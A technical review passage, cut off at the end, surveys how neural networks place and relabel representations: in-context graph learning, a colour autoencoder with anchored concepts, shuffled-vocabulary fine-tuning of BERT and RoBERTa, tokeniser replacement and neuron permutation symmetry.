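Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a graph, such as a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving from each word to a neighbouring one, and gave the model the resulting list. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. For rings, they used random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The main model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

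At each point in the list, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and applied PCA to the averages. As the list grew, the averages began to take the shape of the graph. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. Arditi (2026) repeated the grid experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and found a clear grid after 1,400 tokens. After roughly 1,000 tokens, the model assigned about 90% of the probability to valid next words.

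Since the placement is random, two prompts can put the same 16 words in different places on the same grid. The activations then have roughly the same shape for both prompts, but with the words rearranged. This is close to the relabelling someone might look for after fine-tuning, except that it is temporary.

To measure how well the activations fit a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

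E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the graph links words i and j and 0 if it doesn't. The energy is low when linked words are close together. Unlike a comparison of shapes alone, it depends on which word is where. For example, if seven days are evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1 in the usual order, the energy is 5.3 for a graph that links consecutive days and 17.1 for one that links days two apart, counting each link once.

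Park and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the energy was low because all the words had collapsed to one point. They checked that the energy never reached zero and that results were similar, though noisier, after they standardised the activations. The energy usually reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They also proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the graph's smoothest patterns. On a ring, these are a sine and a cosine, for the same reason that a circulant matrix of word counts gives a circle.

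### Weekdays in a shuffled order

Unlike unrelated words, weekdays already have a strong order that a prompt has to overcome. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a ring in shuffled order and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from that ring. At first the model's predictions followed the ordinary week. That tendency weakened quickly as the context grew, and the model began to predict neighbours from the new ring.

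The activations in layer 21 kept the usual order of the days and added the new one beside it, so the days didn't simply trade places on a single circle. The usual order was still in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A plot of only the first two would not have shown the change, even though the model was already answering according to the new order.

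A ring in the third and fourth components could be left over from training if the shuffled order happened to match a circle the model already had. By the circulant argument, weekdays should already have smaller circles at frequencies 2 and 3, on which the days are in a different order, and these components are a natural place to find one. Of the 23 rings that link no two consecutive days, two have the same order as one of these circles. However, Park and colleagues also found that the energy of the new graph in these components fell as the context grew, which an unchanging circle from training wouldn't explain.

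The surrounding text can also shift the activations for every weekday in the same direction, so a single day may seem to have moved round the ring on a plot. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) controls for this by taking natural excerpts that end in a weekday, replacing that word with each of the seven days in turn, and subtracting the average of the seven activations from each.

### How the new shape could arise

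Arditi suggests that the model can solve the task simply by copying from earlier in the walk, without first building a map of the graph and reading its answers from that map. Two kinds of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, can do this together. Previous-token heads copy information from the token just before, and induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next. This works because any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbours.

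Switching off the four strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on the grid from about 0.90 to 0.60, and switching off 32 lowered it to about 0.40. Switching off 32 other heads at random left accuracy at about 0.85. But the grid was still visible in the activations with the induction heads off, and disappeared only when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads.

In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix each word's activation with those of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors, adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After one step, PCA showed a clear grid.

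We can work out the same step on a ring by hand. Suppose seven unrelated words start with embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, so all are equally far apart. After mixing, the inner product is 1.5 for a word with itself, 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two places apart and 0 for words three apart. These inner products form another circulant matrix, so the words form a circle in the order set by the prompt.

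Mixing could also explain why the old weekday circle survived. Suppose the new ring links days two apart, starting with Monday, Wednesday and Friday. One step of mixing shrinks the ordinary weekday circle to 78% of its radius and enlarges the frequency-3 circle, which already has the new order, by 62%. If the ordinary circle started out much larger, it would still appear first in a PCA plot. This calculation treats mixing as simple addition, but real attention heads transform what they copy.

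Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their theory, activations converge both as the context grows and from one layer to the next, and they prove that this process favours patterns that vary smoothly over the graph.

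Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying can't fully explain the result. They gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of two walks over the same 16 words, one on a grid and one on a ring. When the mixture was even, PCA showed both graphs, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that local copying would have blended the graphs. Principal components are always at right angles, however, so the angles prove little and the argument depends on how clearly each graph appears. In their test with the ring, the normalised energy also rose slightly with context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better fit should have lowered it.

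Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence that the activations affect the answers. They added five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to the last token's activation in a ring prompt, which moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Park and colleagues had also found a partial effect when they gave the last word another word's coordinates along the first two principal components. On rings, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Copying and a usable map may both contribute, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude.

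### Can models use the new arrangement for another task?

A model can continue a walk by copying, without a map of the grid, so a better test is a task that copying can't solve. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. A walk on a square grid fits all eight of the grid's rotations and reflections equally well, so the model can learn which direction is "down" only from the examples.

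Lepori and colleagues tested four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2, which reached at best about 40% accuracy on the 16-word grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The words' activations also fitted the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the new representations largely "inert", meaning that a researcher can detect them but the model doesn't use them for the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

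Later in 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, made the representations more useful by giving the model complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and answers and put the words in different places on the graph, so the examples showed how to use a grid without revealing where any word was in the new one. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models the researchers studied most closely, it rose on all five graphs, with smaller gains as the number of examples approached 32.

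Probes trained to tell which words were neighbours did about equally well with and without the worked examples, the energy barely changed, and the words kept much the same positions relative to each other. The improvement therefore didn't come from a better map. With the examples, the map moved into directions of activation space nearly at right angles to the ones it had occupied before. The model also relied on it more, since removing the map harmed predictions more than it did without the examples, compared in each case with removing random directions.

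A probe trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them. The whole arrangement of words had moved, but each word had kept its position relative to the others. Someone who saw only the probe's errors might wrongly conclude that the words had swapped places.

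## A colour autoencoder whose hues come out in the wrong order

A prompt rearranges a model's words for only one conversation, but the order of a network's training data can have a more lasting effect. Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, found this with a network that sorts colours.

The network is an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Fraser published the work as a series of notebooks, and *Experiment 1.5* describes the basic design. The input is a colour, given as red, green and blue (RGB) values from 0 to 1. An encoder with 16 hidden neurons turns it into an embedding of four numbers, and a decoder with another 16 turns the embedding back into a colour. The decoder corresponds to the head of a classifier, so it can compensate if two colours exchange embeddings.

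The main loss is the squared difference between the input colour and the output. Fraser wanted the bright hues to form a colour wheel, so the loss also has terms that depend on the embedding z = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄). One term, (‖z‖ − 1)², pulls every embedding towards length 1. Another, z₃² + z₄², pulls them into the plane of the first two coordinates. A repulsion term, one divided by the squared distance between two embeddings in that plane, keeps them apart. None of these terms depends on which colour goes where, so all 720 ways of placing six hues on a hexagon satisfy them equally well.

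### Six colours first, the rest later

Fraser introduced the colours in stages. In *Experiment 1.6*, the network saw only red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta for the first 500 steps, then mainly other bright hues until step 5,000, and finally darker and paler colours until step 10,000. In an earlier version, *Experiment 1.3*, the colours could drift between stages, and the final shape was very sensitive to the training settings. Fraser therefore added a term that penalised any movement of the six colours from their positions at the end of the first stage.

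The six colours were meant to settle into a wheel, and the other colours were meant to fill the gaps. This often worked, but sometimes the hues finished the first stage out of order, and the later stages then produced a distorted, "crumpled" space instead of a smooth ball. Fraser spotted the problem in animated plots of the embeddings during training. *Experiment 1.7* gives the frequency as "25%?" of runs, which is an impression rather than a count.

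A short calculation suggests why six colours aren't enough to determine the order. When the hues are in colour-wheel order, each channel is on for three neighbouring corners of the hexagon (magenta, red and yellow for the red channel) and off for the other three, so the decoder can separate the two groups with a straight line. This works for all three channels only in the 12 orders that are rotations or reflections of the colour wheel. In any other order, the decoder has to use its hidden neurons to pick out scattered corners, but that shouldn't be difficult with 16 neurons and six colours.

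The wrong order causes a problem once the network has to embed the hues in between. Suppose red and yellow have swapped places, and the network puts each intermediate hue on a straight line between its neighbours. The line from yellow to green now crosses the line from magenta to red. At the crossing, a yellowish green and a pinkish red have the same embedding, so the decoder outputs the same colour for both. Every other wrong order also produces a crossing, because a closed path through the corners of a hexagon crosses itself unless it follows the edge. The network can avoid the crossing by bending the path or lifting it out of the plane, but then the wheel is no longer flat and round.

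### Why later training didn't repair the order

Fraser thinks six points gave the network too little information about how to unfold the space, and that it settled into an arrangement too early. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, Fraser's account of the project, cites research on critical learning periods, which found that networks are harder to reshape after early training.

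The wrong order of hues arose while the network was training from scratch. The later stages of training resemble fine-tuning, but they didn't change that order.

Early commitment may not be the whole explanation, because two of the added loss terms could also have held the wrong order in place. The term that recorded the six positions copied them whether or not they were in the right order. It was still active at the end of training, so it would have penalised moving the hues into the right order. The repulsion term, active in the first stage, rises steeply as two embeddings approach each other in the plane, which makes it hard for neighbours on the ring to pass each other. Rerunning the stages without the recorded positions would help to separate these explanations.

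*Experiment 1.6* compared gradual changes in the training settings between stages with abrupt ones. Both networks started from the same random weights, and their representations ended up with almost the same shape.

In *Experiment 1.7*, Fraser abandoned the stages, trained on the full range of colours from the first step, and never saw the hues come out of order. Fraser's explanation is that any move towards a crumpled space now raised the reconstruction loss immediately, which fits the calculation about crossing lines. But the experiment also replaced the repulsion term with one based on angles and held red at a chosen point instead of recording six positions, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

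There is better evidence that the new recipe as a whole is reliable. For *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025; published in workshop proceedings in 2026), Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks on all the colours from the start, each from different random weights, and all 60 formed the intended layout. If a quarter of runs were still failing on average, the chance of all 60 succeeding would have been about three in 100 million.

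### What one anchor leaves undecided

The new recipe anchors only red, at the point (1, 0, 0, 0), and pushes the bright hues into the plane of the first two coordinates. *Selective regularization* reports that the other hues then ended up evenly spaced around the circle. The loss doesn't determine whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise from red, so some of their positions can't be known in advance.

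To see this, take any trained network and exchange its green and blue channels at both the input and the output. This only requires swapping some of the weights in the first and last layers. Write S for the exchange, so that S(r, g, b) = (r, b, g), and write f for the old encoder and h for the old decoder. The new network turns the colour x into S h(f(Sx)), and its squared error is

‖S h(f(Sx)) − x‖² = ‖h(f(Sx)) − Sx‖²,

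because exchanging two coordinates doesn't change a length, and doing it twice changes nothing. The right-hand side is the old network's error on the colour Sx. The exchange also maps the RGB cube onto itself, so over the whole cube the errors are the same numbers in a different order, and the average loss is unchanged.

The added terms don't change either, because pure red is still pure red and every colour keeps the brightness and saturation that determine how strongly the training presses it into the plane. But the hues now run around the wheel in the opposite direction, with green at blue's old embedding, yellow at magenta's, and red and cyan where they were.

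Reversing the sign of z₂ in both the encoder and the decoder also gives a mirror-image wheel, and it leaves every output unchanged. The ambiguity therefore doesn't depend on the symmetry of the cube. Since the random starting weights are equally likely to have either sign, each direction should appear in about half of all runs.

As on the hexagon of hues, a second anchor settles the matter unless it holds cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor term is 1 − z · v, where v is the chosen position. Suppose that we also anchor a hue that should be at an angle θ from red. In the mirror-image wheel it is at −θ, so the penalty is

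1 − cos 2θ = 2 sin²θ.

The penalty is 1.5 for yellow, green, blue or magenta and zero for cyan. The best choice would be a hue a quarter of the way round the colour wheel from red, such as lime, which has a penalty of 2.

This is all deduction, and the published record doesn't yet confirm it. In *Experiment 2.6*, which used a single random seed, the written description of one plot puts green on the left and blue on the right, with red's anchor at the top. No other description clearly records a wheel that runs the other way. *Experiment 1.2*, an early version with no anchor and only two coordinates, notes that the wheel's orientation varied from run to run, but doesn't mention mirror images. The 60 networks would be a simple test, because roughly 30 should run each way if the deduction is right.

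The direction in which the hues run around the wheel probably becomes fixed early in training. Fraser and Wielopolski made the anchor strongest in the middle of training, when it turned the wheel until red reached its target. By then, only a flip out of the plane could have reversed the order of the hues, and the loss discourages that.

Without the pressure towards a plane, a single anchor at red leaves the other three dimensions free to rotate around it without changing the loss. In *Experiment 2.5*, which removed that pressure, red was at its anchor, but the other bright hues were in arbitrary positions and no wheel was visible. The network still reproduced colours well, with a largest error of 0.00028 compared with 0.0011 in *Experiment 2.6*, although each figure comes from one run.

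### Removing red from a known position

Fraser and Wielopolski anchor a concept so that they know where to find it after training. They hope eventually to do this with safety-related concepts in language models, and used red as a stand-in.

Their method needs very few labels. Each network trained on 96,064 samples, drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, and on average only 83 of them (about 0.09%) carried the label "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red received the label only 8% of the time, and similar colours sometimes received it too. Fraser and Wielopolski labelled about 108 more samples as "vibrant" and pulled those towards the plane to form a visible wheel.

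They then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of an embedding that points towards red and leaves the weights unchanged. Ablation permanently sets all the weights into and out of red's dimension to zero. The table gives the increase in each colour's squared error, which was almost zero beforehand.

| Network | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
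| Red anchored | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Red anchored | Ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Red's dimension isolated | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Red's dimension isolated | Ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

We would expect an error of 0.25 if the network returned middle grey instead of red, and 0.33 if it returned a random colour. So both methods removed red, but ablation in the anchored network also removed cyan. Cyan is opposite red on the wheel, at about (−1, 0, 0, 0), and depends on the same dimension. Suppression doesn't affect cyan because it acts only on embeddings that point towards red. Fraser explains in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that nothing had prevented the network from using red's dimension for other colours.

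To isolate the dimension, Fraser and Wielopolski gave the network a fifth coordinate and added loss terms that pushed every colour away from red's axis. The terms were strong early in training and weaker later, when the anchor pulled red into the cleared space. Ablating the dimension then removed red without measurably damaging cyan.

The table shows selected networks, not typical ones. From each set of 60, Fraser and Wielopolski shortlisted those with the best trade-offs between several measures, then chose the one whose errors most closely followed each colour's similarity to red. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fit averaged 0.95 for suppression in the anchored networks and varied little between runs. For ablation in the isolated networks, it averaged 0.86 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

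These results would be the same whichever way the wheel ran, since red and cyan have the same positions in both versions. But green and blue swap places, so someone who removed whatever was at green's usual position would remove blue from a mirror-image network. One anchor is enough to remove the anchored concept, but it doesn't reliably determine where the others are.

The experiments also use a much simpler setting than language models. Colours have three dimensions and an obvious measure of similarity, and a formula can generate the labels. Abstract concepts such as deception lack these advantages and may need far more labelled examples. Fraser and Wielopolski had to vary the strength of the loss terms by hand during training because they found no fixed values that worked. Anchoring many concepts at once could make the terms conflict. In a transformer, information might also bypass the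 anchored layer through residual connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged.

They also didn't test what happens to an anchored concept when someone fine-tunes the network on other data without the anchor. The reconstruction loss is the same for any rotation of the embeddings that the decoder can undo, so it wouldn't return red to its anchored position if the new training moved it.

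## A pretrained language model given a shuffled vocabulary

A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to place, compared with the few hundred colours in Fraser's networks, and an experimenter can put nearly all of them in the wrong place at once by shuffling the vocabulary. To do this, they choose a fixed permutation of the words, replace every word in the text with the word it maps to, and fine-tune the model on the result. For example, "dog" might become "seven" everywhere it appears. The language keeps its grammar and its patterns of which words occur together, but the model starts with an embedding for "seven" that it learned from text about numbers.

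### The exact solution

A language model stores its tokens' starting embeddings in a table with one row per token. The layers above the table form the model's body, which receives the rows but not the names. Write E[w] for the old row of token w, and suppose the shuffle turns w into π(w). Now build a new table with

E′[π(w)] = E[w] for every token w,

and move the output vectors in the same way. A shuffled sentence then sends the body exactly the vectors that the original sentence used to send, and the model gives π(w) the probability that it used to give w. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, states this as a lemma, as one step in a theoretical argument that next-word training doesn't favour either reading direction. Nothing in the body has to change.

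The new table contains the same points as the old one, with the names permuted. Since real words are unevenly spaced, this is almost always a geometry-changing relabelling. If "seven" now stands for "dog", for example, it moves away from "eight" and ends up near whatever word now stands for "cat". An experimenter who chose the permutation can easily check whether fine-tuning found this solution by comparing the new row for "seven" with the old rows for "dog" and "seven". If the body also trained, the whole table may have rotated, so comparing distances between rows is safer. The experimenter already has the list of pairs, so they don't need to match the two vocabularies by their geometry.

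The solution is exact only if the shuffle acts on tokens. Many models split rare words into pieces, so shuffling whole words can give one piece several unrelated uses. If "cat" becomes "audible" and "bravery" becomes "visible", the piece "ible" is now used to write both "cat" and "bravery", and no permutation of the rows will restore the original model.

### BERT on scrambled English

In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer Google language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards. They scrambled whole words in the training and test data identically, using two methods. One paired words of similar frequency that BERT splits into the same number of pieces. The other paired words at random, so that "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "kitsch theatrically tranquil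 andys loaf shorty lauper".

Four of the tasks require one label per example: the sentiment of a passage (SST-3), whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). The other two require a label for every word, either its part of speech (EN-EWT) or whether it belongs to a name (CoNLL-2003). For comparison, the researchers trained an LSTM, an older type of network. It had about a million weights and started from ready-made GloVe word embeddings. The scores below are accuracies or F1 scores out of 1, averaged over several random seeds.

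| Task | BERT, ordinary English | BERT, similar frequency | BERT, random pairs | LSTM, ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| QNLI | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MRPC | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EN-EWT | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

On the first four tasks, BERT did better on scrambled English than the LSTM did on ordinary English. Matching the frequencies raised scores by only one to five points. A simple word-counting classifier trained on ordinary English did much worse on the scrambled text, so the scrambling had destroyed the meanings, and matching the frequencies had not helped by pairing similar words such as "good" and "great".

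To test whether BERT was just relearning the words from the scrambled data, Wu, Liu and Potts also trained BERT models of various depths from random weights on the same text. Pretrained models did better on the first four tasks, and the advantage grew with depth, but pretraining made little difference on the two word-labelling tasks. GloVe embeddings made almost no difference to the LSTM's scores on scrambled text, which suggests that the LSTM was learning more or less from scratch.

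These controls show that BERT's pretrained weights were useful, but they don't show where the words ended up. Wu, Liu and Potts didn't compare the fine-tuned table with the original or with its permuted version. In another control, they froze all of BERT and trained only a new head, and scores on three tasks fell considerably. So something below the head had to change, but it could have been the table, the body or both. Training only the table would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

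The MRPC result illustrates why recovered accuracy isn't evidence of recovered geometry. The task has only about 3,700 training pairs, each with a yes-or-no label. A thousand words can be put in about 2^8,530 orders, but 3,700 yes-or-no answers can form only 2^3,700 patterns. On average, a vast number of orders would give the same answers to the whole training set, so the labels alone can't be relied on to identify the right one. BERT still scored 0.82, close to its 0.86 on ordinary English. It may have counted the words two sentences share, which doesn't require knowing what the words mean and still works after any consistent shuffle, because sentences that share a word also share one when scrambled.

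Words that don't appear in the training text are a further obstacle. In a classification task, the gradient of the loss is zero for their rows, so those rows don't change, apart from any shrinkage from weight decay.

### Shuffled embeddings, reset embeddings and changed word order

In *Oolong*, Wu, Papadimitriou and Tamkin (2022) separated the damage caused by a shuffled vocabulary from other kinds. They tested RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, using three random seeds for each experiment. In one condition they swapped tokens. In another they reset the embedding table to random values, which destroyed the arrangement of the points as well as their names. Other conditions kept the vocabulary and changed the word order.

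They also tested whether it helps to continue pretraining on the altered English before fine-tuning on the tasks. This extra training used about 15 million tokens, 0.45% of the amount used to pretrain BERT. The table gives the drop in the average GLUE score relative to ordinary English. The last three figures in the final column are calculated from the paper's scores for individual tasks.

| Change | Fine-tuning only | Further pretraining first |
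|---|---|---|
| Embeddings reset | 40% | 18% |
| Tokens swapped | 21% | 18% |
| Words in random order | 13% | 10% |
| Words in reverse order | 10% | 6% |
| French or Japanese word order | 7–9% | 2–4% |

(The paper's task-by-task table seems to have some headings in the wrong place. Scores that match the 21% drop appear under two foreign-language tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, while the columns for swapped tokens and words match the 40% drop.)

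Swapping the tokens' vectors did about half as much damage as resetting them to random values. Wu, Papadimitriou and Tamkin suggest that the body of the model benefits from receiving vectors that lie in a plausible region of the space. This benefit may not depend much on the detailed geometry, because the swapped table also keeps the average and spread of the original. Random vectors with the same average and spread would be a useful control. *TokAlign++* (2026), on moving models to new vocabularies, includes such vectors among its baselines, along with vectors copied from randomly chosen old tokens.

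After further pretraining, the swapped and reset models had the same 18% drop, so neither had reached the exact solution, which would have brought the drop to zero. Their embedding tables may still have differed, but *Oolong* reports no distances between embeddings.

The clearest evidence is from CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. RoBERTa scored 0.58 on ordinary English, and guessing scores 0. Swapping tokens leaves the grammar intact, so a model with the permuted table should still be able to score 0.58. In every condition that changed the vocabulary, the score was 0.00 after fine-tuning alone and no higher than 0.06 with further pretraining. Scores this low can therefore rule out the exact solution, though a high score would not have been enough to confirm it.

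More data might have given a different result. With 15 million tokens of data and a vocabulary of about 50,000, each vocabulary entry appears about 300 times on average, and rare ones appear far less often.

### Training a new table under a frozen body

A trainable body can compensate for changes in the table, such as a rotation, but a frozen one can't. With the body frozen, a new row is useful only if the body already treats that vector as the token's role requires, just as a frozen head limits where a classifier's features can go. For a shuffled vocabulary, the permuted table would still give exactly the old loss, but a rotated copy of it generally wouldn't. Some freedom remains, since two words with nearly the same use could exchange rows with little change in the loss, and rare words have little effect on the loss wherever their rows are.

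Neither scrambling study tried this, but Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) did so with real languages in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. They first trained a BERT model on English, then froze its body and trained a new embedding table from scratch on text in another language. The two tables shared only a few special symbols, such as the one that marks a hidden word, and these could act as anchors.

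Artetxe and colleagues then fine-tuned the body on an English task with the English table frozen, and afterward replaced that table with the one for the other language. The model had no labelled examples in the new language, so it could do well only if the new rows worked with a body that had learned the task through English rows. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages, the basic method averaged 67.8%, against 71.1% for models trained on English and the other language together. Separate position embeddings for each language and some noise during fine-tuning raised the average to 70.0%.

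This is better evidence of alignment than the scores on scrambled English, because the model couldn't relearn the task in the new language, but it's still a measure of behaviour. De Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, looked at the rows themselves. They froze the body of the smallest GPT-2, an English model from OpenAI, and trained new tables for Italian and Dutch from random starting values. They then found the nearest Italian and Dutch tokens to a sample of English ones. Some were correct translations, such as "mentre" and "terwijl" for "while", and "vestiti" and "kleren" for "clothes". They judged 200 pairs by hand and accepted 85% of the Italian matches and 89% of the Dutch ones.

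With a frozen body, training on text alone put most of the sampled words close to where their English equivalents were. This is the closest result to a recovered permutation, although the languages differ in more than vocabulary and the researchers did the judging themselves.

However, freezing the body doesn't guarantee success. The same method worked poorly on the next size up of GPT-2. The larger model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 81 for Italian and 185 for Dutch, compared with 44 and 49 for the small model. De Vries and Nissim suggest that training may have stopped too early or reached a poor local minimum. In Artetxe and colleagues' experiments, training occasionally failed to reach a good solution for Greek, Thai and Swahili when the position embeddings were also trainable. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) found that the approach worked badly for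 XLM-R, a model already trained on many languages. It attributes this to XLM-R's embeddings for different scripts occupying different regions. New rows start at random in one common region, and training doesn't move them to the right one.

Two vocabularies can also become aligned without any freezing if one model trains on both from the start. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) describes a way to test this by adding 2,048 to every token's number, which creates a "Fake-English" with the same structure as English but no tokens in common. In a similar experiment, *Wine is Not v i n* (2021) found that BERT gave English and Fake-English compatible representations, measured by how often a search retrieved the right counterpart. But no token in that experiment started with another word's meaning, so training didn't have to undo an earlier arrangement.

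### Replacing the tokeniser of a working model

Developers face a practical version of the problem when they replace a model's tokeniser. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, July 2026) describes how Liquid AI did this with a model of 8 billion parameters, roughly doubling its vocabulary to cover languages such as Hindi and Thai. The researchers kept 63,151 of the 64,400 old tokens, but each had a new number, so they copied each token's row to its new position. This is the exact solution above, applied by hand. They started each new token's row at the average of the rows for the old tokens that spell it.

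The change initially lowered the model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points. Training only the new rows, with everything else frozen, recovered 4.8 of those points, and further training of the whole model recovered the rest. The researchers had to freeze the copied rows during the first stage because they drifted in harmful ways when trained. Those rows already suited the model's body, so even a correct arrangement can deteriorate when the training data shift, in this case towards the newly added languages.

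Other recent work confirms that starting with the right correspondence between tokens matters. *TokAlign* (2025) matches the tokens of an old and a new vocabulary and finds that better matches give a lower loss at the first training step. *BuzzASR* (2026) replaces the tokenisers of speech recognition models for 17 languages. The median character error rate was 7.4% when the new embeddings were built from the old ones and 15.1% when they started at random.

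*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) goes further and tracks the positions of individual tokens. It fine-tuned a model on a harder number sequence that needed a vocabulary twice as large. The 256 old tokens kept their embeddings, and the new ones started at random. PCA plots from before and after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning show that the old tokens moved only slightly, while the new ones gradually joined the existing arrangement. A shuffled vocabulary is a harder case because every token starts in another token's position in a well-organised arrangement.

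### Models whose input embeddings carry no meaning

Fine-tuning could also adapt to a shuffled vocabulary by changing the body and leaving the embedding table mostly unchanged. Experiments with fixed, meaningless embeddings suggest that a body can compensate for the table in this way, at least when it trains from scratch.

In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (October 2026) trained models with about 1.7 billion parameters in which each token's input was its number in binary. The 16 binary digits, repeated 128 times to fill the available width, stayed fixed during training. Nothing in this scheme placed tokens with similar meanings close together at the input. One model used the ordinary binary numbers and another used a scrambled version of them. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, the ordinary version scored 52.4%, the scrambled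 version 51.4%, and a model with a trainable table 57.8%; guessing would score 25%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the scores in the same order were 42.8%, 42.3% and 47.7%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) used three seeds for each type of smaller model and found that fixed codes did about as well as a trainable table. It also cautions that one successful recoding doesn't prove that every permutation of the token numbers would work equally well.

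The choice of fixed vectors can affect how quickly a model learns. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) computed each token's vector from a picture of its characters, and found that replacing the pictures with random noise made training five to ten times slower. Bochkov also reports scores on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, of 22.3% with fixed embeddings and 11.4% with trainable ones. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference is weak evidence about ability.

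A pretrained body would have enough capacity to adapt to a shuffled vocabulary. Specifying one order of 50,000 tokens takes about 700,000 bits, or less than 100 kilobytes, and even BERT-base has tens of millions of weights in its body. It is less clear whether gradient descent would adapt the body, because the body would have to replace what it had learned about the old embedding rows, while moving the rows would let it stay the same. The body and the rows could also each make part of the change, as the head and features do in some linear classifiers.

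Comparing the table before and after fine-tuning could show which had happened. If the body had adapted to the shuffle, "seven" would still be next to "eight" in the table, even though the model now used it to mean "dog". It would be close to its new neighbours only in later layers.

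## Whether features keep their places when a language model is fine-tuned

Shuffling a vocabulary forces a language model to change what its tokens mean, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. After a model is trained to follow instructions, for example, "seven" still means seven. The model's representations of months, colours and other families of words could still trade places if this didn't increase the loss. Whether they do seems to depend largely on where training starts, so it helps to compare networks that began from different random weights with networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

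### Many equivalent copies and one starting point

As in the example of the six hues, reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the network computes, since W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x) for any permutation matrix P. If neuron 1 responds to wheels and neuron 2 to fur, swapping their incoming weights moves fur to neuron 1, and swapping their outgoing weights means the next layer still applies the same weights to fur. A layer with 2,048 neurons, a normal size for a small language model, has about 10^5,894 possible orders.

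Random starting weights make every order of the neurons equally likely, because exchanging two neurons' starting weights would only make them exchange roles in the trained network. Two networks trained separately therefore have practically no chance of ending up with the same order.

Fine-tuning starts from one of these copies and may be able to reach the others, which have the same loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, for a certain kind of small network, adding one neuron per layer is enough to join all the copies into a single connected set.

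A spare neuron lets the features for wheels and fur swap neurons without raising the loss. If neuron 3 has outgoing weights of zero, its incoming weights can change to match neuron 1's without affecting the output. The outgoing weights can then move gradually from neuron 1 to neuron 3, since the two now compute the same thing and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Neuron 1 is now spare and can take over from neuron 2 in the same way, and neuron 2 can then take over from neuron 3, which completes the swap. The loss stays constant throughout, so the gradient doesn't push the network along this route. Random noise would have to move thousands of weights through the steps in the right order.

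Such a move would keep the distances between categories but break any probe or other tool that someone had fitted to the old neurons.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

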